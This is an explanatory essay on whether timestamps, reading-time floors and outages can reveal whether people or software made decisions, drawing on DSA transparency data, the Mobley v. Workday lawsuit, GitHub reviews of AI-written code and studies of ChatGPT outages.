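The EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to explain why in a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record includes the dates of the content, the decision and the record itself. The platform must also declare whether it detected the content by automated means, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. With reliable declarations, researchers could count how often people and software each make fast and slow decisions, and so calculate a likelihood ratio.

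In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) define the moderation delay as the time from the posting of content to the decision, and the upload delay as the time from the decision to its appearance in the database. They analyzed 131 million records submitted over ten days in November 2023 by very large platforms of all kinds, including shops and app stores. For content posted after the database opened, the moderation delay averaged 3.9 days and the upload delay 9.6 days, so treating a record's date as the date of the decision would have caused an average error of more than a week. Google Shopping submitted more than half of the records and took longer to report its decisions than to make them, so it probably accounts for much of the upload delay.

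The moderation delay averaged 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened. Kaushal and colleagues call the difference a significant acceleration and suggest that platforms had improved their processes or prepared for the law. But the way they divided the data would produce a large difference anyway, because content posted after September 25 could be at most 64 days old by the end of the sample, while older content could have been online for years.

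On social media, fast decisions were somewhat more likely to be automated. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, studied 156 million records from the database's first two months. Platforms declared 60.7% of the decisions fully automated, 31.5% partially automated and 7.7% not automated. They used a regression to compare decisions on the same platform about the same type of content and violation. An increase of one standard deviation in the moderation delay multiplied the odds of full automation by 0.761, which would lower a probability of 60.7% to about 54%. Automated detection of the content multiplied the odds by 32. The delay was therefore weak evidence of automation, even if every declaration was true.

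*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) compares the platforms with one another, using 353 million records from the database's first 100 days.

| Platform | Most common declaration | Time from posting to decision |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automation (100%) | Same day for 100% |
| TikTok | Fully automated (92%) | Same day for 89% |
| LinkedIn | Automated detection, human decision (64%) | Within a week for 90% |
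| Instagram | Automated detection, partially automated decision (93%) | Within a week for 82% |
| Snapchat | No automation (74%) | Within a week for 81% |
| Facebook | Automated detection, partially automated decision (99%) | Within a week for 72% |
| Pinterest | Human detection, partially automated decision (98%) | More than 30 days for 71% |
| YouTube | Automated detection, human decision (51%) | More than 30 days for 71% |

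The two fastest platforms made opposite declarations about automation. Slow decisions were no clearer as evidence. YouTube declared 28% of its decisions fully automated, although it made most of them more than a month after posting. A platform can run new software on old videos, and the delay then includes the years before the software existed. For decisions about accounts, the creation date can be the date the user registered, so if a platform suspends a ten-year-old account for something its owner wrote that morning, the record can show a delay of ten years.

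### What X declared

X declared that it had made all 466,400 of its decisions without any automation and on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination "very implausible". The claim of no automation also contradicts X's own transparency report for a partly overlapping period, which attributed 36.5% of the actions against content and 74.3% of those against accounts to automation. During the 100 days, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X that covered its content moderation, among other subjects.

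Automation alone does not easily explain the dates either. If users posted evenly throughout the day and every decision took one minute, one decision in 1,440 would fall after midnight, on the day after the post. About 324 of X's 466,400 decisions would then have a one-day delay. If every decision took one second, about five would. X may have entered the same date in both fields, in which case the records contain no information about its speed.

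A timing test calibrated on these records would be badly misleading. If X's decisions were used as the human sample and TikTok's as the automated one, all of the human decisions would be same-day, compared with 89% of the automated ones, so the test would treat a same-day decision as slight evidence of a person.

### When a decision counts as automated

Other platforms' public reports also differed from their submissions to the database. Facebook reported that it had removed 46.7 million pieces of content automatically in about five months, 94% of the total, and Instagram reported 75.1 million, or 98%, but neither declared any fully automated decisions in the database. TikTok reported that 45% of its content removals, excluding advertisements, were automatic, but Trujillo and colleagues found 95% in the database.

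The discrepancies at Facebook and Instagram may come from how the database defines a fully automated decision. Its instructions require that no human intervened in "the entire decision-process", but do not specify where that process begins or ends. Meta, which owns both platforms, has people check the accuracy of its systems and may count this as human involvement. Trujillo and colleagues argue that a decision should count as fully automated unless a person took part in detecting or judging that particular content. The UK's data protection regulator similarly does not count people who only design or build a system as human involvement in its decisions.

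Some declarations of human decisions are doubtful because they cover so many decisions in one day. On October 5, 2023, YouTube made 732,400 decisions, compared with a daily median of 112,800. Almost all of them disabled advertisements, and YouTube declared that it had used no automation. At 30 seconds per advertisement, the work would have taken more than 760 people an eight-hour day. Trujillo and colleagues consider the declaration implausible but could not investigate further. People may have made a few decisions about advertisers or rules, which software then applied to all the advertisements, as Weibo seems to have done with a phrase.

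### Dates without times

Even if the declarations were accurate, the database would be too coarse to show whether anyone had time to read a post. It gives dates without times, so a same-day decision may have come one second after posting or 23 hours later. If Weibo's deletions were in the database, most would have a delay of zero or one day, and the peak at 5 to 10 minutes would not be visible.

LinkedIn made far fewer decisions at weekends, which Trujillo and colleagues attribute to fewer moderators working and fewer people using a professional network on their days off. The moderation delay, even measured in whole days, could help separate these explanations. If moderators are away, content posted on a Saturday should often wait until Monday, but if only users are away, the delay should stay the same.

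In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the European elections of June 2024. They concluded that the early concerns about transparency and accountability still applied a year after the database opened. The platforms' reported moderation did not change significantly around the elections. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database's structure had hidden the changes.

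In July 2025, the European Commission introduced a standard format for the platforms' reports and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first standardized reports with 630 million records from the second half of 2025. Some platforms' reports and records still conflicted because the platforms prepared them by different procedures. LinkedIn's weekly pattern continued. Facebook and Instagram submitted no records for two days at the end of July and caught up on August 1. An outsider could easily mistake this gap in reporting for a pause in moderation.

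The new format does not let outsiders check a declaration. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a record now has 35 fields, and every published record includes a declaration of whether the decision was automated, but nobody can reconstruct the decision from the record. This is partly because the database is meant to cover a huge number of decisions and must exclude personal data.

### Labels timed to the second

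Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, publishes more precise times. Its moderation service attaches labels such as "porn" or "rude" to posts, and anyone can download the log. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analyzed 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025 and used the delay between post and label as an indicator of automation. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". They conclude that software labels sexual and graphic content, while labels that require more judgment depend more on people. This agrees with Bluesky's own transparency report.

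The speed of Bluesky's "porn" labels is strong evidence of automation. Bluesky applied the label to 7.3 million posts in the sample, an average of one every four seconds throughout the year. A large staff could handle that number, but could not label half of the posts within about seven seconds, because reviewers would have to see each one almost as soon as it appeared and judge it at once.

The long delay for "rude" is weaker evidence of human judgment. Bluesky's users can report posts to the moderation service, and days may pass before anyone reports a post. Even if software then labeled it immediately, the delay would still be days long. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues would need to know when each report arrived and whether a person opened it before the label appeared.

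## Overnight rejections and quick approvals as signs that no person decided

Derek Mobley applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 the same morning. By his account, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that used Workday's recruiting software, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him as a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He cited the hour of the rejections in arguing that software had turned him down.

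### What the judge inferred from the hour

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, but allowed the claim that its tools had a discriminatory effect. She relied on the timing of the rejections twice. To sue Workday as the employers' agent, Mobley had to allege that the employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. Lin wrote that the rejection emails he received in the middle of the night supported a "plausible inference that the decision was automated".

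She also found that the timing, together with the number of rejections and the alleged bias in Workday's training data, supported an inference that the algorithms were rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. is evidence that software made the decision, but it is almost no evidence of why, because a program that judged applicants purely on their qualifications would also work at that hour.

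Both inferences had to meet only a low standard because Workday had filed a motion to dismiss. HRExaminer's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes this motion as a legal "So what?" in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true. The judge therefore accepts the allegations and reads them in the plaintiff's favor. They must suggest more than a sheer possibility of wrongdoing, but they don't have to show that it is probable. An inference can meet this standard even if another explanation is more likely.

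Lin also lacked the information needed to estimate how likely automation was. A complaint naturally features the most striking rejections, but at least one employer, Hewlett Packard, turned Mobley down the month after he applied. To weigh the night-time emails, an analyst would need at least the times of all his rejections.

The total number of rejections matters too. Workday later told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software since September 2020. If people had made all of those decisions, and only one rejection in 100,000 had gone out at night within an hour of the application, there would still have been 11,000 such rejections. Some of the applicants who received them would reasonably have suspected that a machine had made the decision.

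### A model, a rule or a delayed email

At least three things could explain a rejection sent at night. A learned model may have rejected the applicant, a fixed rule set by the employer may have excluded them, or a recruiter may have decided during the day and left the software to send the email later.

The third explanation fits many night-time emails, but it fits the one from Unum badly. Mobley applied at 12:55 a.m., so nobody could have assessed his application the previous afternoon. If both times are correct, any assessment took place within the next 55 minutes. A recruiter could have been working late or in another time zone. If the times are US Eastern, for example, it was mid-morning in India. A recruiter might also have decided the previous afternoon to close the vacancy, leaving software to reject everyone who had applied or would apply overnight. In that case a person made the decision,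 but without assessing Mobley's application.

If a recruiter abroad and a closed vacancy are both unlikely, the 55-minute rejection is fairly good evidence of automation, but it does not show which kind. See and Tyman (2024), two employment lawyers, point out in *Mobley v. Workday* that the rejection might only reflect an employer's "knockout" criteria or minimum qualifications. According to Weber (2025), in *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*, Workday said that employers can set questions that lead to automatic rejection, such as whether the applicant may legally work in the United States or is available at weekends. It said that employers make the final decision on everyone who passes this first screen.

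Timing alone doesn't show whether the software behind the night-time emails evaluated applicants with AI, applied an employer's criteria or only delivered the rejections, and the lawsuit depends on the distinction. Lin compared a vendor that only carries out an employer's criteria to the maker of a spreadsheet, who would not be legally responsible if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40. She also said that an email provider is not responsible for the rejections it delivers.

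The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) made the mismatch between timing and the legal question clearer. It allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and had not recommended them, and if the AI's result had reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. Workday had argued that its AI could not reject anyone unless the employer took some part. Lin answered that this would not defeat the claim, because software can take part in a decision without making it alone.

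The following invented cases, all involving applicants over 40, show how the timing can point the wrong way.

| What happened | Impression from the timing | Within the 2025 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores an applicant "low"; a recruiter sees the score and rejects the applicant three days later at 3 p.m. | A person decided | Probably |
| AI rejects an applicant within a second at 2 a.m. | Software decided | Yes |
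| An employer's fixed rule about weekend work rejects an applicant within a second at 2 a.m. | Software decided | No |
| A recruiter rejects an applicant without any AI score, and software sends the email at 2 a.m. | Software decided | No |

The first applicant may have a claim even though the rejection looks entirely human, and the last two have none even though theirs look automated. A "low" score counts only as probable because Lin left the parties to work out exactly which scores amount to a missing recommendation.

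### The case through 2026

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit* describes four more applicants who joined the lawsuit in February 2025. They said they had submitted more than 3,000 applications between them and that some rejections had arrived within minutes. Each also reported at least one "automated" rejection email. When Lin allowed the age claim to proceed for a larger group that May, she again applied a standard close to plausibility and left assessment of the evidence for a later stage.

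Two rulings in 2026 limited the evidence that the applicants can get from Workday. On May 29, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The court also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court refused because the data belongs to the employers, who keep it in separate accounts that Workday is not free to open. Testing the timing would require the applicant data, or at least a record of when each application arrived and when its status changed, so the applicants may have to seek it from hundreds of employers.

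In June 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss a revised complaint. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's response that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". That ruling, too, concerned which claims the law allows and did not settle how the software had treated any applicant.

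On September 14, the applicants asked Lin to certify the lawsuit as a class action. They still cited rejections that came within hours as a reason to doubt that a person had reviewed each application, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday replied that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

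Workday's most detailed answer came in two filings on November 10, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then, and Workday argued that for the overwhelming majority there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. It added that applicants' sworn statements described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features as from nearly 500 that had not.

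If that comparison is accurate, an applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether the AI was involved. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the AI had no effect. The applicants cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Rejection or silence is the usual outcome everywhere, so two groups of employers could receive the same complaints even if one group rejected older applicants noticeably more often.

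Comparing the same two groups of employers would test the timing well. If employers without the features send as many rejections at night, and as many within an hour, rules or mailing schedules probably explain those emails. If fast night-time rejections are much more common at the 112 employers with a feature, the AI becomes a more likely explanation, although larger employers might both buy more AI and use more automatic rules. Workday's comparison, as Bot Mutiny describes it, covers outcomes but not times.

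As of early December 2026, no court had tested the inference from the night-time emails against evidence. The hearing on the class action and the age claim is set for March 9, 2027.

### Drivers' accounts and refused appeals

Dutch courts looked more closely at what a company's staff had done in a dispute over Uber drivers' accounts. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Uber answered that employees in its risk team had investigated each case. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in April 2023 that Uber had not shown that the employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. The appeal court noted that Uber had not explained what qualifications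 and knowledge those employees had.

Uber had to explain how the review worked because it knew and the drivers did not. Proof that employees were on duty when an account closed would not have answered the court's objection, since an employee can be present and still contribute nothing to the decision.

In October 2025, creators complained after YouTube removed their tutorials on installing Windows 11 in ways that Microsoft does not support. YouTube refused some of their appeals so quickly that the creators suspected nobody had watched the videos. YouTube restored the videos but denied that an automation problem had caused either the removals or the refusals.

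Both sides could have been partly right. If YouTube rejects an appeal over a 20-minute video after five minutes, no reviewer can have watched it all at normal speed. But a reviewer could have read the title, skipped to one passage and confirmed the earlier decision. The speed would then be evidence of a superficial human review, and the later restoration would be evidence that the review reached the wrong result. Neither would establish that software decided the appeal.

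### The reading-time floor

The argument about the video compares the time available for a decision with the least time in which someone could take in the material. That minimum is the reading-time floor. For a written file it is roughly

floor = number of words that the decision requires / reading speed

plus the time for any other necessary step, such as opening an attachment. In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined the results of 190 studies and estimated that adults read English nonfiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Because some people read much faster than average, an investigator who wants to avoid false accusations should use a generous speed, such as 400 words a minute.

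Suppose a program proposes to approve a loan and a bank employee must confirm the proposal. The file has 2,400 words, which an average reader needs about ten minutes to read and a very fast one needs six. The log shows that the employee clicked "approve" 90 seconds after opening the file. Even a very fast reader could have read only 600 words in that time, a quarter of the file. If a proper decision requires reading the whole file, this approval was not one, regardless of what the employee was thinking.

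Logs often record when an employee approved each file but not when the employee opened it. The intervals between approvals are then misleading, because an employee might read ten files in the morning and approve them all within a minute before lunch. A daily total avoids this problem. An employee who approves 120 files in an eight-hour day has at most four minutes for each, so even a very fast reader could not have read them all. At 50 files a day, the limit is 9.6 minutes, which is enough for a fast reader but not for an average one. The total does not show which files went unread.

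The most widely reported figure of this kind comes from health insurance. ProPublica found in 2023 that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refused payment requests.

A time above the floor proves little, because the log records how long the file was open, not how long anyone read it. The employee may have answered the phone or gone for coffee. An employer could also have its software disable the "approve" button for the first six minutes, so that every approval would pass the test. And someone who reads every word may still accept whatever the program proposes, because they trust it or fear having to justify a different decision.

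A person can properly decide an easy case in a short time. If a job requires a nursing license, a recruiter can see in seconds that an applicant doesn't have one and reject them without reading about their previous jobs. The minimum time for a refusal is often shorter than for an approval because one failed condition is enough to refuse, while someone who approves a loan has to be satisfied that every condition holds. The word count in the formula should therefore include only the words needed for that decision, which may be one line of a long file.

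People also make some decisions quickly even when the case isn't easy. Ladders, a job site, reported in 2018 that recruiters spent an average of 7.4 seconds on their first look at a résumé. Even a look that brief is human review, so a recruiter could realistically reject an application within a minute of its submission. In Mobley's case, the rejection came after 55 minutes, far longer than a recruiter would need.

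Quick rejections are suspicious mainly because applications normally wait in a queue. Suppose a recruiter clears the queue once every four hours. An application that arrives at a random time has about a 2% chance of reaching the recruiter within five minutes. Someone who applies for 100 such jobs should expect about two rejections that fast, so two would not be evidence of automation. If 50 came that fast, recruiters working this way could not plausibly have sent them all.

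If the times are above the floor, an investigator with the log can still check whether they vary with the case. Files of 5,000 words should usually take longer than files of 500, and files with contradictory documents should take longer than consistent ones. If the median is 40 seconds for both short and long files, the employees are probably not reading most of the long ones. Longer times for long files are weaker evidence that employees read them, since a large file may also take longer to load or contain more boxes to tick.

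### How quickly people accept AI-written code

Software development offers unusually good records of people approving a machine's work. On GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, a contributor proposes a change through a pull request, and someone with permission merges it into the project. Public projects show when each pull request was opened, which account merged it, and what changed in between.

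The minimum reading time is considerably longer for code than for prose, at least for a careful review. A study of code reviews at Cisco in 2006 found that when reviewers covered more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. At that speed, a 300-line change takes 40 minutes to review. If someone merges it five minutes after the pull request opens, nobody reviewed it carefully in that time, but someone may have done so earlier. A programmer who asks an AI agent for a change can read it on screen before opening the pull request, and on a small project the same programmer then merges it. GitHub would show only a few seconds between opening and merging, even if the programmer had spent an hour reading the change beforehand.

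The time to merge can be misleading in the other direction too. GitHub lets people approve a change in advance and have the site merge it once the automatic tests pass. The merge may then happen at 3 a.m., hours after anyone last looked at the code. As with a delayed rejection email, the visible time is when the decision was released, not when a person made it.

Studies of AI agents on GitHub suggest that people do not accept everything the agents propose. In 2025, Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan collected about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects accepted them less often than pull requests by people, although the agents often worked faster. Miku Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further changes.

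In the remaining 45.1% of the merged requests, someone or something found a reason to revise the code after it was submitted, which is more informative about review than a merge time would be. A second program may have requested the revision, since automated reviewers also comment on pull requests, so an investigator would need to check who asked for it. A change merged without revision may still have had a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong.

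Faros AI, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests than teams with low use, while their review times were 91% longer. Review time in such data usually includes the wait before anyone starts reading. The longer times are therefore at least as likely to come from twice as many pull requests waiting for the same number of people as from more careful reviewing.

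### Approval given in advance

Programmers who work with an AI agent also approve its individual steps. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it edits a file or runs a command, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose with experience and exceeded 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

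Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction.

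The change matters for timing evidence because the second kind of supervision leaves few records when all goes well. A user who watches closely for 20 minutes and sees nothing wrong produces the same log as one who has left the room. An automatic approval takes almost no time, so its response time would correctly indicate that nobody considered that step. But it would not show that a person had decided beforehand to allow all such steps, much as an employer sets a screening rule before anyone applies.

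The longest periods without a human message are getting longer. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. These figures come from one product and are almost a year old, and they measure how long the agent worked, not how long a person was absent.

Approval by hand is not necessarily more attentive. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and it introduced a mode in which a model screens the agent's actions, partly because people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many. The acceptance rate alone does not show how common this inattention is, because users who read every request carefully would also accept about 93% if that share of the requested steps were harmless. An investigator would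 have to know how many harmful requests users accepted, or compare how long they took over a request to delete files with how long they took over a trivial one.

Anthropic also tried to estimate human involvement in the much wider range of agents that other companies build on its models. About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic cannot see what happens in its customers' offices, so it relied on a model's reading of the requests to infer whether people were involved.

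### What counts as meaningful involvement

European law does not set a minimum time for a human decision. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies an automatically generated result without actually influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. Under these guidelines, as under the UK's draft guidance, the person involved should have the authority to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

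The reading-time floor is legally relevant because of the last condition. A person who spent 90 seconds on a file that takes at least six minutes to read did not consider all of it, so the log is evidence against meaningful involvement if the unread part was relevant. The other conditions have little to do with time, since an employee can study a file for an hour and still lack the authority to refuse the loan.

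The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on meaningful human intervention lists time pressure among the circumstances that can undermine a review. The UK's ICO has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Under the ICO's approach, a record of very short reviews would make an organization's position harder to defend, but a record of long ones would not by itself prove genuine assessment.

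The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through system design. High-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, must allow the people overseeing them to understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The Act does not say how long they should spend on a case. A fixed time would be hard to defend because it would be too long for an applicant who lacks a required nursing license and too short for a disputed fraud allegation.

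A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes the length of the final review even less important. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and lenders use them to decide on loans. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee might spend half an hour on each application and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The timestamps would then suggest that a person had taken time to decide, but the relevant decision under Article 22 would be the score, which a program calculated before the employee opened the file.

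## Outages, holidays and signed decision records as stronger tests

A steady pattern such as a quiet night can have many causes, and an outsider cannot remove them one at a time. An interruption removes one part of the process at a known time and leaves most of the rest in place. Suppose the credit scores a lender relies on are unavailable for one morning while its employees are at their desks. If the employees keep deciding applications at their usual rate, they can work without the scores. If decisions stop until the scores return, the process depends on them, which months of ordinary timestamps would not have revealed.

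Interruptions are also harder to fake than a nightly pause, which anyone can program. Few programmers would make their software stop for an unexpected strike or snowstorm.

### Setting up the comparison

Public holidays that only some regions observe offer a simple test of whether decisions depend on staff. January 6 is a public holiday in Munich but not in Hamburg. Suppose an insurer handles claims in both cities and an analyst knows which office is responsible for each claim. On a typical working day, the Munich office decides 400 claims and the Hamburg office decides 500. On January 6, Munich decides 20 and Hamburg 450.

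The holiday is the event, Munich is the affected group, Hamburg is the unaffected group, and the outcome is the number of claims decided. Hamburg's total fell by 10%, perhaps because early January is a slow time for insurers. Munich's total would probably have fallen by 10% too, to 360, if the office had been open. It fell to 20, so the holiday removed about 94% of the expected decisions. Without Hamburg's total, the analyst would have had to guess how much of the drop was seasonal.

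The result could still be misleading, because people in Munich also have the day off and may file fewer claims. A program that decides each claim on arrival would then slow down too. To rule this out, the analyst can follow only the claims that arrived late on January 5. If these wait until January 7 in Munich but not in Hamburg, a shortage of new claims cannot explain the delay.

Queues can also hide an office's dependence on its staff or its AI system. Decisions that employees made on January 5 may reach customers on the holiday, making it look as if the office didn't need its staff that day. During an AI outage, employees may keep working for hours from recommendations the system produced earlier. A surge after the interruption is useful evidence because it suggests that cases were waiting for the missing staff or system.

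Fallback systems can hide dependence on a particular office or AI provider. Hamburg's employees might take over Munich's claims for the day, or the insurer might switch to a second AI provider within seconds. An interruption that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that stops everything. Planned holidays are also a weaker test than unexpected closures, because an insurer can set its software not to send decisions on holidays.

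If an analyst can observe both kinds of interruption, the combination narrows the possibilities.

| | Decisions continue while the AI service is down | Decisions stop while the AI service is down |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions continue while staff are away** | Neither is necessary, or each has a substitute | Software can finish cases without the staff |
| **Decisions stop while staff are away** | The staff can finish cases without the AI service | The process needs both |

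A short interruption may coincide with an ordinary lull. If an office decides an average of one case an hour, at random times, a two-hour outage would pass without a decision 14% of the time even if it had no effect. Three such outages would all pass without a decision only about 0.2% of the time. People who work in bursts leave long gaps more often, so the analyst should count how often gaps that long occur on ordinary days.

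The analyst should also write down beforehand which result would support which conclusion. Li's interpretation of the Moltbook shutdown lacked this safeguard, because the agents' return in either order could have counted as confirmation.

### Wikipedia without ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG is a program that finds and reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for between a few days and several weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these outages as natural experiments and measured how quickly bots, people using special tools, and people working unaided reverted bad edits.

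During ClueBot NG's outages, the median time to revert almost doubled, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper. The vast majority of automated reverts normally came within a minute of the edit, and no other tool took over these early reverts. At first, a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reverted, but the share eventually reached its usual level.

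A coincidence is unlikely, since something else would have had to slow the reverts during each of the four breakdowns. Geiger and Halfaker found that Wikipedia needed the bot because they measured how quickly bad edits were reverted. If they had checked only whether those edits were eventually removed, they would have concluded that the bot was unnecessary.

It is less certain who did the extra work. The study's abstract attributes it to "other agents", which could include software, while Geiger (2013), in a post about the study, attributes it to people. If Geiger is right, human editors could make the bot's decisions, but far more slowly.

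ClueBot NG edits from its own account, so its role in making decisions was visible without an outage. Studying outages is more useful where the software's role is hidden. If most of a company's fastest refusals stopped during an outage while the slower ones continued, an outsider could reasonably conclude that the company had two ways of deciding.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Investors rarely disclose whether they consult a chatbot before they trade, so Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study this in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that they examined eight major outages between February and August 2023, during which trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% lower than average.

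The decline in trading was larger for companies that had released news just before or during a ChatGPT outage, when investors have the most to read, and for companies owned by institutions that trade in and out of stocks quickly. A wider internet problem could have reduced both ChatGPT use and trading, but it would not obviously produce either difference. Cheng and colleagues also found that trades moved prices less during the outages, which they interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading.

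Retail investors, who trade for themselves, reacted similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and found that retail volume was 5.6% lower during outages. Retail trades per stock fell by 6.3%, or about four per interval. The result held when the paper excluded outages shorter than half an hour and days with company news, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

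Trading volume can show that fewer people traded, but not whether those who did were following ChatGPT. The direction of their trades is better evidence of that. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that measured how closely trades followed the sentiment an AI system would assign to the news. Retail investors began to trade in line with this sentiment soon after ChatGPT's release, and they stopped doing so during outages. A broken website or a distracted investor could explain a pause in trading, but would less easily explain why people who kept trading stopped agreeing with an AI.

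Most of these studies describe whole markets. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies individual hedge funds, so it comes closer to showing what one organization depends on. Funds that adopted generative AI earned annual abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points higher than other funds. Better-run funds might have adopted AI sooner and earned more anyway, so the researchers used ChatGPT outages to check whether AI itself contributed.

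An outsider watching a single office has far fewer events to analyze than a stock exchange produces. If decisions come at random times, the outages must span a period in which the office would normally make about 1,100 decisions for a 6% drop to be twice the typical random variation. A complete stop is much easier to detect, but a company that uses AI for only some of its work would not stop completely.

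On July 19, 2026, ChatGPT failed for users in regions including the United States, Europe, India and Japan, according to OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026). Users complained of slow responses as well as error messages, so some may have been able to keep working. A partial failure like this makes it hard to define the affected group.

Alternatives to ChatGPT are also more common than in 2023. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools and that fears of one outage shutting down the market are therefore unwarranted. A test that follows only ChatGPT could now miss a bank's dependence on AI if the bank switched to Claude or Gemini during an outage. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that accounts for this by comparing how stocks react to news with and without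 outages of all three services.

### Programmers during Italy's ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Most outages affect everyone at once, but the ban applied to one country, so neighboring countries could serve as an unaffected comparison group.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They report in the abstract that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, but this figure refers to software releases by users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. These users normally had a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity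 did not fall.

Kreitmeir and Raschky reported results for four measures of activity in each of two groups over those two days, and only this one of the eight was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about a third of the time. Releases were their preferred measure, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely.

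A new version replaced this paper the following year. For *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), they enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the unaffected group. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after it, which kept Good Friday out of the data. For each measure they calculated

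effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

The ban had no significant overall effect on output. On an average day, 23.1% of users did some productive work in public projects, and the ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 2.1, so a large drop in activity is unlikely. However, the share of users who closed at least one issue (a bug report or other task) on a given day fell by about a third, from an average of 1.4%.

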